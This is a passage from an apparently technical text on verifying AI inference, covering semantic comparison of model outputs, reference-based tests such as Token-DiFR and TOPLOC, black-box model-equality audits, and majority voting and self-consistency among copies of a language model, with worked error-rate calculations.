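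The inputs can also differ without anybody altering them. In the early 1980s, according to Ammann and Knight, Shepherd, Martin and Morris proposed giving two programs sensor readings from successive moments. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. Its system, DiverseAV, sends sensor data alternately to two copies of the driving software. Each copy processes only part of the data, so duplication takes less computation. The paper claims high coverage of both transient and permanent hardware faults, with little or no change to the driving software. The comparator has to allow for the car's movement between one copy's picture and the other's, which is a metre at 20 metres per second and 20 pictures per second.

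Comparing a detector's outputs on altered views of a picture can help an operator judge the detector, even when no action depends on the comparison. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) run a detector on several altered views of each picture and average how well the boxes overlap. They use this average as a sign of reliability in service, where nobody has labelled the correct answers. As with any agreement between copies, a detector that makes the same mistake in every view can also score high.

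### Comparing answers in words

Free text needs comparison by meaning more than any other type of output does. In the Feynman test, at least 92% of pairs of answers differed, yet "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both correctly name his birthplace. A comparator that could group answers with the same meaning would eliminate most of these false alarms.

One way to compare answers by meaning is to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. In *Semantic Consistency Verification for Hedged AI Inference Requests*, Kala, Rabani and colleagues (2026) propose sending the same request to two inference systems, computing an embedding of each answer and reporting an inconsistency if the two are too far apart. The paper is a technical disclosure that describes the invention but does not test it. The method takes little compute, but closeness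 between embeddings only roughly indicates similar meaning. "Take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" have nearly the same words and topic, so a tolerance wide enough to accept harmless rewording may also treat them as equivalent.

A stricter comparator can use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other. This should separate the two doses, but it would also separate "Queens, New York" from "New York City", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. The engineer could instead check whether the answers contradict each other. That test would accept both birthplaces, but also any answer too vague to contradict anything.

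A model that judges answers makes errors, which limit how well the comparator detects faults. Suppose the judge calls 5% of equivalent pairs different and 10% of different pairs equivalent. If healthy copies always meant the same thing, the false-alarm rate would be 5%, far below the 92% for an exact comparison, and the judge would catch 90% of the outputs whose meaning a fault had changed. If healthy copies gave answers with different meanings 20% of the time, the false-alarm rate would rise to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. One alarm would then multiply the odds of a fault by only about four.

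A language model that judges whether two outputs agree also needs protection from faults, since it replaces the simple comparator that the voting formula assumes is reliable. It may judge the same pair differently on different runs, for the same reasons that other language models' outputs vary. If it is a copy of the network under test, it may accept a false statement because it learned the same error.

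Even a perfect judge would raise false alarms on questions with several right answers. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives the example of programs that look for a root of an equation. Two correct programs may find different roots, and the comparator will treat the difference as an error. Similarly, two healthy copies of a network asked for a good cat name will probably give different names. Comparison by meaning suits questions with one right answer that can be worded in many ways.

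Comparing outputs by meaning misses faults that change only the wording. This does not harm the user, but it can leave a damaged chip in service until it corrupts an answer that matters.

### When matches do not form groups

Exact equality sorts outputs into clear groups because it is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. For example, with a tolerance of 0.5, 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 does not match 10.8.

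The same can happen with text. Suppose one copy gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens, another as New York City and a third as Manhattan, and the judge matches any two answers that don't contradict each other. New York City matches both of the others, but Queens and Manhattan contradict each other. Queens and Manhattan each have the support of two of the three copies, so the result depends on how the voter groups the answers.

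| How the voter forms groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pair in a group must match | Two overlapping groups of two, with no winner |
| Any chain of matches joins a group | One group of three, which contains a contradiction |
| Each answer must match the first one in the group, and Queens arrives first | Queens and New York City outvote Manhattan |
| The same rule, but Manhattan arrives first | Manhattan and New York City outvote Queens |
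| The answer with the most matches wins | New York City |

Matching every answer to the first one in its group can deliver the wrong birthplace if a faulty copy answered first. Accepting chains of matches is also risky, because with more copies, small differences can add up and connect answers that are far apart. Choosing the answer with the most matches gives a correct result here, but it favours vague answers, since a copy that replied "in the United States" would match all the others.

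Errors by the judge can cause the same trouble even when all the answers are equivalent. If it wrongly marks 5% of equivalent pairs as different, and its errors are independent, it will mark exactly one of the three pairs as different in 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 13.5% of healthy trios. The problem is rarer for numbers. With the tolerance of 4.24s, each pair has a 0.27% chance of differing by more than that, so at most 0.8% of healthy trios contain a mismatch.

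An engineer can restore clear groups by making the model finish with an answer in a fixed form, such as a number, a letter or one of the customer-support actions, and comparing only that. The voter can then use exact equality, though it no longer checks the rest of the text. Fixed categories also bring back the consistent comparison problem. When a customer's message is on the border between needing escalation and needing clarification, two healthy copies that interpret it almost identically can put it in different categories.

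## Testing many outputs against a trusted copy

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded some answers, though most were normal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults and explains why the company's engineers took weeks to find them.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some users received many poor answers and others received none.

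The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from sampling code that Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code used a fast, approximate top-k search to find the most likely tokens. A compiler bug made the search return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the most likely token could be excluded. A workaround that engineers had added for another problem in December 2024 hid the bug until they removed it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the second and third faults as one bug, but Anthropic traced them to separate causes.

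All three faults looked like ordinary variation. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could get a bad response on one request and a normal one on the next, which can also happen through sampling. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the resulting complaints from normal user feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

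Noise can hide such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions, and healthy servers answer 80% of them correctly while the wrong servers answer 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, but chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Even if 16% do, accuracy falls by only 3.2 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for mismatches, detecting the 0.16-point fall 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate would take more than 800,000 questions.

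An evaluation that marks each answer right or wrong produces only one result per answer, though an answer may contain hundreds of tokens. Engineers can get far more evidence from the same answer by checking each token against a trusted copy, an instance of the network that they assume to be correct.

### Scoring text that already exists

Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite the incident as a reason for Token-DiFR, a method they published in November 2025. DiFR stands for "divergence from reference", and the reference is the trusted copy. The copy under test must sample with a known seed but otherwise generates text as usual.

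Once the answer is complete, the trusted copy processes the prompt and the answer together and computes the logits at every position. It uses the seed to rebuild the Gumbel noise that the tested copy should have added, and finds the token that it would have chosen itself. If this token is v and the tested copy's token is c, the score for the position is

score = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀),

where ℓ is a logit, g the noise and T the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same.

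In the earlier customer-support example, the totals were 3.60 for escalating the case and 2.31 for looking up the order, so a healthy copy would escalate. If the tested copy looked up the order instead, its score would be 1.29, far more than rounding could normally explain. If the random number for escalation were 0.68 instead of 0.9, the totals would be 2.30 and 2.31, and a healthy copy would look up the order. A tested copy that escalated would score only 0.01, which is consistent with a harmless rounding difference. An exact comparator would treat both mismatches the same way.

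If two copies each write their own answer, they continue from different texts after the first mismatch. Token-DiFR avoids this by having the trusted copy compute each choice from the text the tested copy has written so far. If the tested copy wrote "New York City" where the trusted copy would have written "Queens", the score records one mismatch, and both copies continue from "New York City". A 1,000-token answer therefore provides 1,000 usable comparisons.

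The check is also faster than having a second copy generate its own answers, because a model can process existing text in parallel, typically three to five times as fast as it generates new text. Engineers can also check only a random sample of answers, since a persistent fault will show up in many of them.

The method averages the scores over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Before averaging, it applies the cap mentioned earlier to very large scores and to tokens that the trusted copy's filters would have excluded.

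### Setting the threshold and measuring success

The threshold depends on what healthy copies score. Karvonen and colleagues measured these scores for three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each in nine configurations. Five were healthy but differed in the chip, the number of chips or the inference software. The other four each contained one error: an 8-bit cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The first two are forms of quantization, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, here 8 or 4 instead of the intended 16. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, though its tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

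They also simulated a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignores the logits and picks at random from either the two or the 32 most likely options. They used half the tokens to set the caps and thresholds and the other half to test them.

The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B when the tested and trusted copies ran on the same type of chip. The last two columns leave out tokens that the trusted copy's filters excluded, about 0.04% of the healthy copy's tokens.

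| Tested copy | Tokens that match | Average score | Score that 1 token in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 2.69 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 8.02 |

Three-quarters of the tokens match even when the noise is entirely wrong, because most tokens in ordinary text are so predictable that noise rarely changes them. A match is therefore weak evidence that a network is working correctly, and most of the information comes from the size of the gaps at the mismatches.

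Karvonen and colleagues measure success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache, which changes the output less, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

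AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms, so even a value above 0.999 doesn't mean near-certain detection. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, the AUC at 300 tokens was 0.9993, but it fell to 0.977 when only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms were counted, on a scale where 0.5 is still chance. Assuming the paper used the standard version of that scale, which fits its figures, the test caught about 95% of faulty batches on average within that limit. With 1,000 tokens, the restricted AUC rose to 1.0000.

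If only one batch in 10,000 comes from a faulty copy, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for every real one. Testing the suspect copy again on new text removes most of the alarms that arose by chance. However, a healthy copy that scores high because it runs on a different chip will score high again, so retesting does not remove that kind of false alarm.

The batches in these experiments were random samples of tokens from many answers. Neighbouring tokens in one answer are more alike, so a single long answer probably provides less evidence than a random batch of the same size.

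An intermittent fault is harder to detect if the operator averages scores across all traffic. Suppose Anthropic's misrouted requests had raised the scores as much as 4-bit weights did for Llama. If those requests made up 0.8% of a mixed batch, the average score would rise by only about 0.0003, and detecting that would take roughly 200,000 tokens, even with no hardware differences between servers. An operator who kept a separate average for each server could detect one that handled only misrouted requests after a few hundred tokens.

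### When healthy hardware varies more than the fault

For the two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues detected every misconfiguration within a few thousand tokens, even when the healthy copies used different chips and software. Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder. When they calibrated the test on healthy runs of this model from both A100 and H200 chips, the average score could not separate a temperature of 1.1 from healthy variation. At 10,000 tokens the AUC was only 0.77, and the test caught essentially none of the faulty batches when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

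The formula for the score explains why this fault is so hard to see. A copy at temperature 1.1 picks token c because ℓ꜀ + 1.1g꜀ is at least as large as ℓᵥ + 1.1gᵥ. Rearranging this gives

score ≤ 0.1 × (g꜀ − gᵥ),

apart from rounding and filtering. The noise values of two competing tokens seldom differ by more than a few units, so the score is rarely above 0.3 or 0.4. In the experiment, only one in 1,000 of the tokens that passed the filters scored above 0.21. When a healthy A100 generated the text and an H200 checked it, one in 1,000 scored above 4.

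The average also failed to detect the smaller of the two sampling bugs, which picks at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Many of these picks happen to be the right token. The remaining errors are large but so rare that normal differences between healthy hardware hide their small effect on the average.

For such cases, Karvonen and colleagues propose instead setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaging what remains, so that only rare, large gaps count. With 10,000 tokens, this method detected the small sampling bug perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They recommend it for subtle faults in general but demonstrate it only for this bug.

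For the temperature change, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B when both copies used the same chip and software. An operator who controls both copies can arrange this, but the trusted copy may then have the same compiler bug as the copy being tested. Anthropic's approximate search gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a trusted copy that selected its tokens on an ordinary processor could have exposed the bug.

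The paper also suggests running several detectors in parallel, each suited to a different kind of fault. They all use the same logits, so the extra computation is small, but their false alarms add up. Four detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate can together flag up to 4% of healthy batches.

### Deciding which variation is healthy

No statistical test can determine whether a difference is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues had to make that judgment when they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's inference software. Its tokens matched the trusted copy's only 95% of the time, and its large scores were about as big as those from an 8-bit cache. They left these runs out of the healthy group for their main results. When they included them, an 8-bit cache also became hard to detect. A user who considers the Hugging Face software acceptable would have to settle for the weaker test.

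A simpler calibration, suggested for practical use, needs only one trusted configuration. The engineer introduces a small change, such as an 8-bit cache or a temperature of 1.1, measures the resulting scores, and treats any score up to that level as healthy. This avoids testing every acceptable combination of chip and software, but the test will also accept real faults that produce scores in that range.

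A test in November 2025 applied the method to five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. It used a temperature of zero, which removed the need to know the seeds, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's scores were close to those of an unmodified model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three scored higher. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template for arranging the conversation and an older system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The test correctly detected this difference in configuration, but that does not show that the answers were worse. A high score can point to a fault in the computation only if the operator gives both copies exactly the same text, including the parts that users never see.

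### Comparing internal values

When two copies choose the same token, Token-DiFR provides almost no information about small errors in the calculation behind it. Comparing the network's internal values, called activations, can reveal such errors even when the output is correct. Storing all the activations would take thousands of numbers for every token, so researchers compress them into short fingerprints.

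*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its method records the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial. The trusted copy recalculates the values and rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if their remaining digits differ too much.

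Ong and colleagues chose these limits from their own measurements. Healthy copies running on different chips and software differed in at most 28 exponents. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. The method made no errors in their tests, which also covered swapped models and changed number formats. But they warn that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation is small, and they did not test compressed caches.

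Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, makes a fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix that both copies share. This can reduce more than 4,000 numbers to eight while roughly preserving the distance between two sets of activations. A large distance between the fingerprints indicates a fault. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed 300. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about four tokens on Llama and up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed chips. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

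Fingerprints show only that the network's calculation fits the text, so they miss errors in how tokens are chosen. If a sampling bug picks the wrong token, both copies process that token and obtain the same activations. Neither fingerprint method would have caught Anthropic's top-k bug, which affected the choice of token after the network had computed its logits. Token-DiFR checks that choice, so the two kinds of test are more useful together. Fingerprints also require changing the inference engine to save them while it generates the text.

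### Tests without a shared seed

Some services do not let users set the seed or do not disclose how they sample. An engineer can still collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It adds the average similarity of answers within each of the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If similarity means an exact match, this is the measure from Batu and colleagues described earlier. That measure is weak for long answers because they almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character, so partly matching answers also provide evidence.

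The test can set its alarm threshold by shuffling the answers. It repeatedly mixes the answers from both groups, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. The test raises an alarm if the real grouping gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They had decided beforehand to accept a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same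 statistic to the tools an AI agent selects. The tools come from a short list, so exact matches are common enough to use.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a trusted copy by ranking their answers. For each of 100 prompts, the test takes one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, and ranks them all by how unlikely their tokens are under the copy's probabilities. If the service is healthy, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If too many of the service's answers land near one end, or too many in the middle, the service is using a different distribution from the copy's.

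The rank test did better than the test from Gao and colleagues in most comparisons, but neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The rank test flagged these versions about 5% of the time, the same rate at which both tests were designed to flag healthy copies. When Zhu and colleagues ran healthy models on a different chip, the rank test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials and the test from Gao and colleagues in 8% to 14%.

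They found a more striking false alarm in a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials. The missing space hardly affected the rank test, which uses the tokens' likelihoods rather than their positions.

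Both tests need far more computation than Token-DiFR. In the rank test, the trusted copy has to generate 10,000 answers to test 100. Token-DiFR needs one pass over each answer, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it detects 8-bit quantization within a few thousand tokens. None of these papers compares the methods on the same models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the trusted copy gives to each token in the text. It takes less computation, with one pass and no seed, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. It is better at detecting a wrong temperature, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the text. For Llama, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 increased the average from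 about 0.5 to 0.62. Cross-entropy also detected the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR's average had missed.

Cross-entropy is a single average over the whole text, so two errors can cancel out. For example, a lower temperature can offset the increase caused by quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama until its cross-entropy looked normal, a detector based on cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They were simulating a dishonest provider, but two accidental misconfigurations could have the same effect. The average also depends on the topic, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, so the trusted copy's healthy range has to come from similar prompts.

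### Faults that leave too little evidence

All of these tests need a trusted copy with the right weights. The developer of a closed model has one, but its customers do not, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. An alarm shows only that the two copies differ. If the trusted copy is faulty, every healthy copy will appear faulty. If both copies contain the same error from training, the scores will be normal.

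The tests also work best on faults that persist. Karvonen and colleagues did not test one-off hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a register. Suppose such a fault changes one token in a batch of 5,000 from Llama. Capping scores at the 99.9th percentile of healthy scores generally works well for quantization. With that cap, about seven tokens in a healthy batch already receive the maximum score, including about two that the filters exclude. The fault adds one more, however wrong the token is, so the average hardly changes.

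An engineer could raise an alarm on the largest single score instead. The filters would normally exclude a blatantly wrong token, but most healthy batches of 5,000 also contain at least one excluded token, so an alarm on every excluded token would go off for most healthy batches. If the engineer ignored excluded tokens and set the limit at 4.3, only about 5% of healthy batches would set off the alarm, but the test would miss the most blatant errors. It would also miss a plausible wrong token, because a healthy batch can easily contain a score of 1.29, the gap in the customer-support example. Later tokens add no evidence if the tested copy has recovered, because both copies then continue correctly from the same wrong token. A flipped bit that remains in the cache or the weights can leave more evidence, since it affects many later tokens.

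The trusted copy checks text that the system has already produced, so it may catch an error too late for the user. The check shows which token the trusted copy would have chosen at the first suspicious position, but the text after it depends on the wrong token. To deliver the right answer, the trusted copy would have to write the rest itself, one token at a time.

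## Voting among copies of the same network

Tests against a trusted copy usually detect a fault only after the system has used many of the faulty outputs. With three or more copies, a system can instead have them vote on each answer before acting on it. If the copies draw their random numbers independently, the vote can correct an unlucky draw as well as a fault. The examples below use answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, so the voter can count exact matches.

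### What extra copies add

Suppose a network answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. As more copies vote, the share of "yes" votes settles near 70%, so "yes" becomes almost certain to win, whether or not it is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for any number of possible answers, plurality voting converges on the network's most frequent answer. In plurality voting, the answer with the most votes wins even if it has no majority. With enough copies, the system is therefore almost always right on questions where the network's most frequent answer is correct, and almost always wrong on the rest.

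How fast this happens depends on the margin γ, the gap between the probabilities of the two most frequent answers. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), K independent votes return the most frequent answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2),

where m is the number of possible answers. If a network splits 90% to 10% on a yes/no question, the formula guarantees 99% with 15 copies, though five are enough in practice. If it splits 51% to 49%, the formula asks for about 23,000 copies, and the true number is still about 13,500.

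Most sets of questions mix easy and hard ones. Suppose a network has a 0.9 probability of correctly answering each of the easy yes/no questions, which make up 80% of a set, and a 0.3 probability for each of the other 20%. The last column of the table shows what the k-out-of-n formula predicts from the network's average accuracy of 78%.

| Copies voting | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Formula applied to the average |
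|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 81.5% | 98.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

As copies are added, the vote's accuracy rises at first because it improves quickly on the easy questions, then falls as it gets worse on the hard ones. The formula is far too optimistic because a wrong answer from one copy suggests that the question is hard, so the other copies will probably get it wrong too. In the example, 64% of a single copy's errors come from the hardest fifth of the questions.

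Bay and Yearick measured this dependence as a correlation, where 0 means that copies succeed or fail independently and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The correlation is 0.34 in the example and was between 0.40 and 0.61 for Llama models on mathematics problems. On any one problem, the copies failed almost independently (a correlation of 0.0007), but an engineer who measures only average accuracy cannot use that fact.

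In experiments, the accuracy of voting levels off as attempts are added, as the theory predicts. On school-level mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 77% of problems correctly with one attempt, and voting raised this to 87%. Accuracy rose no further with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, although nearly every problem had at least one correct attempt. On competition problems, voting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 27% to 45% within roughly 64 attempts, after which it stayed level.

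Voting can also lower accuracy. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that extra votes on a physics test improved the answers to easy questions but worsened those to difficult ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of the problems. Neither of the two simple signals it tested, the level of agreement and the model's uncertainty about each token, identified the problems on which voting would help.

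### Self-consistency

If the answer is a single token, a large vote gives about the same result as temperature zero but uses more compute. A greedy copy always picks the most likely token, so in the yes/no example it would reach the limit of 80% by itself. The results can differ when a model reasons before it answers, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same final answer. Greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the most frequent answer.

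Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the variation between a model's outputs to make it more accurate. Their method, self-consistency, samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Using 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school-level mathematics from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to its text did not improve on this (74.1%).

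Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning to lead to the same answer and mistakes to lead to different ones. Self-consistency fails when the right answer is not the most common one. On a task that required the last letters of four words, a 20-billion-parameter model scored zero with and without voting. The method also needs answers in a fixed form, or some way to decide which free-text answers match.

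Wang and colleagues wanted to correct reasoning errors, not hardware faults, and drew all their samples from a working model. But a fault-tolerant system has to handle a copy whose votes are systematically wrong.

### Voting with a faulty copy

Suppose three copies answer a yes/no question by majority vote. Healthy copies are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, and a fault makes one copy always wrong. The vote is then right only if both healthy copies are right, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time, so a single healthy copy would do better. The healthy copies disagree 18% of the time, and the faulty copy then gives the wrong answer a majority.

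If one of five copies is always wrong, at least three of the four healthy copies must be right for the majority vote to be correct. This happens 94.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% when all five are healthy. The system can tolerate the fault, but it needs five copies where a conventional system would need three.

If three copies share a seed and their arithmetic matches exactly, the two healthy copies always give the same answer, so they outvote the faulty one whenever that answer is right.

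| Three copies | All healthy | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 97.2% | 81% |
| Shared seed and identical logits | 90% | 90% |

Repeatable copies mask the fault completely, but they are no more accurate than one healthy copy. Independent copies gain accuracy when all are healthy and lose it when one is faulty. Their average accuracy on such questions is higher than that of repeatable copies unless a copy is faulty more than 44% of the time. Repeatable copies are the better choice when one fault must not make the output worse, or when many hard questions are expected. If each healthy copy is right 30% of the time, three healthy independent copies are right only 21.6% of the time, while repeatable copies stay at 30%.

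The voting record can help find a persistent fault. In the example, the faulty copy disagrees with each healthy copy 90% of the time, while the healthy copies disagree with each other only 18%. After the operator removes the faulty copy, the system is right 90% of the time if it breaks ties at random. Milder faults take much longer to find, as the earlier calculations for two copies showed. A transient fault may spoil only one vote, which lowers the chance of a right answer to that question from 97.2% to 81% and leaves almost no evidence in the record.

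### Refusing to answer

A system that can stop safely doesn't need an answer to every question. Raising k, the number of matching votes it requires, replaces some wrong outputs and some right ones with refusals. The table shows this for five healthy copies and the mix of easy and hard questions above.

| Matching votes required | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
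| 3 of 5 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% | 82.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74.1% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 87.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 47.3% | 3.4% | 49.4% | 93.4% |

Requiring all five copies to agree cuts wrong outputs by four-fifths but leaves about half of the questions unanswered. Nearly all the remaining errors are on hard questions, where the copies are wrong 98.6% of the time when all five agree.

A strict rule also makes the system more sensitive to a fault. When four of the five copies must agree, one copy that is always wrong raises the refusal rate from 15% to 34% and lowers the share of right outputs from 74% to 53%. When all five must agree, the system refuses 95% of questions and gets the rest wrong, because the faulty copy never votes for the right answer. The jump in refusals would at least alert the operator.

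Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, prove that raising the voting threshold k cannot increase the share of questions a group of identical models answers correctly, though it can make the answers the group does give more dependable. In tests with 50 instances of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, stricter voting raised the accuracy of the answers given from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on longer arithmetic expressions.

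In another test, a smaller Llama model extracted findings from 500 hospital reports on heart patients. For the severity of a leaking mitral valve, the model alone was right 70% of the time, and ordinary voting raised this to 74%. Under the strictest voting, which left some reports unanswered, about 93% of the answers given were correct. Strict voting suits a hospital that can pass the unanswered reports to a person, but it is less useful for a vehicle that has to decide immediately whether to brake.

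### How much agreement proves

An operator can see how many copies agree on an output but not whether it is right. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) defined the correctness factor, the probability that an output is right given that i votes agree on it. They studied separately written programs, but their calculation applies to any independent votes that are equally accurate.

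The reliability of a majority vote depends heavily on the number of possible outputs. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no", any copies that are wrong give the same answer. Suppose three copies are each right 90% of the time. If two vote "yes" and one votes "no", the "no" cancels one "yes", so the chance that "yes" is right is 90%, the same as for a single copy. If all three agree, the chance is 99.9%. With ten possible outputs and equally likely errors, when exactly two of the three copies agree, their answer is right 98.7% of the time, because two copies seldom make the same mistake.

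McAllister and colleagues prove that with r possible outputs, extra votes help only if each vote is right with a probability above 1/r. With three possible outputs, copies that are right 40% of the time exceed this limit, but requiring a majority among three such copies would still lower accuracy to 35.2%, because they often give three different answers. McAllister and colleagues therefore propose accepting the most common output and breaking ties at random, which raises accuracy to 42.4%. If 11 votes split 5, 3 and 3, their rule accepts the output with five votes, which a majority rule would reject.

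The limit of 1/r assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely. In a simulation with 11 possible outputs, McAllister and colleagues made almost every error produce the same wrong output. Five voters that were each right 95% of the time then failed as a group 0.12% of the time, the same rate as with only two possible outputs. With three equally likely wrong outputs, they would have failed about 0.05% of the time.

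Language models fall somewhere between these cases. In Bay and Yearick's competition problems, the small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. On the other problems the vote got right, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to win without a majority.

More recent models may scatter their errors less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights and almost 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also left fewer problems where choosing among different answers could matter, so the total harm was smaller than this result might suggest. But two matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they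 would be if errors stayed as scattered as they are without reasoning.

Some voting methods use more information than the vote count. Maximum likelihood voting uses each program's failure history to calculate which output is most likely to be right. Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested it on separately written programs in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*. They also describe a variant that warns the user instead of answering if no output is likely enough to be right. If all the voters are equally reliable, the method normally gives the same result as counting votes, so it offers little for healthy copies of one network. Althoubi tried weighting votes by a model's own confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none beat a simple vote after correction for the number of tests.

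The calculated probability can also be badly wrong when questions differ in difficulty. In the yes/no example, an operator who knew only the average accuracy of 78% would calculate that five matching votes are right 99.8% of the time. They are actually right 93.4% of the time, so the real error rate is more than 30 times the calculated one.

### Voting at every step

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has only a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error, and practically no chance of finishing a million-step task without one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that votes after each step. Voting only on the complete result wouldn't help with a task that long, because hardly any copy would produce a correct one.

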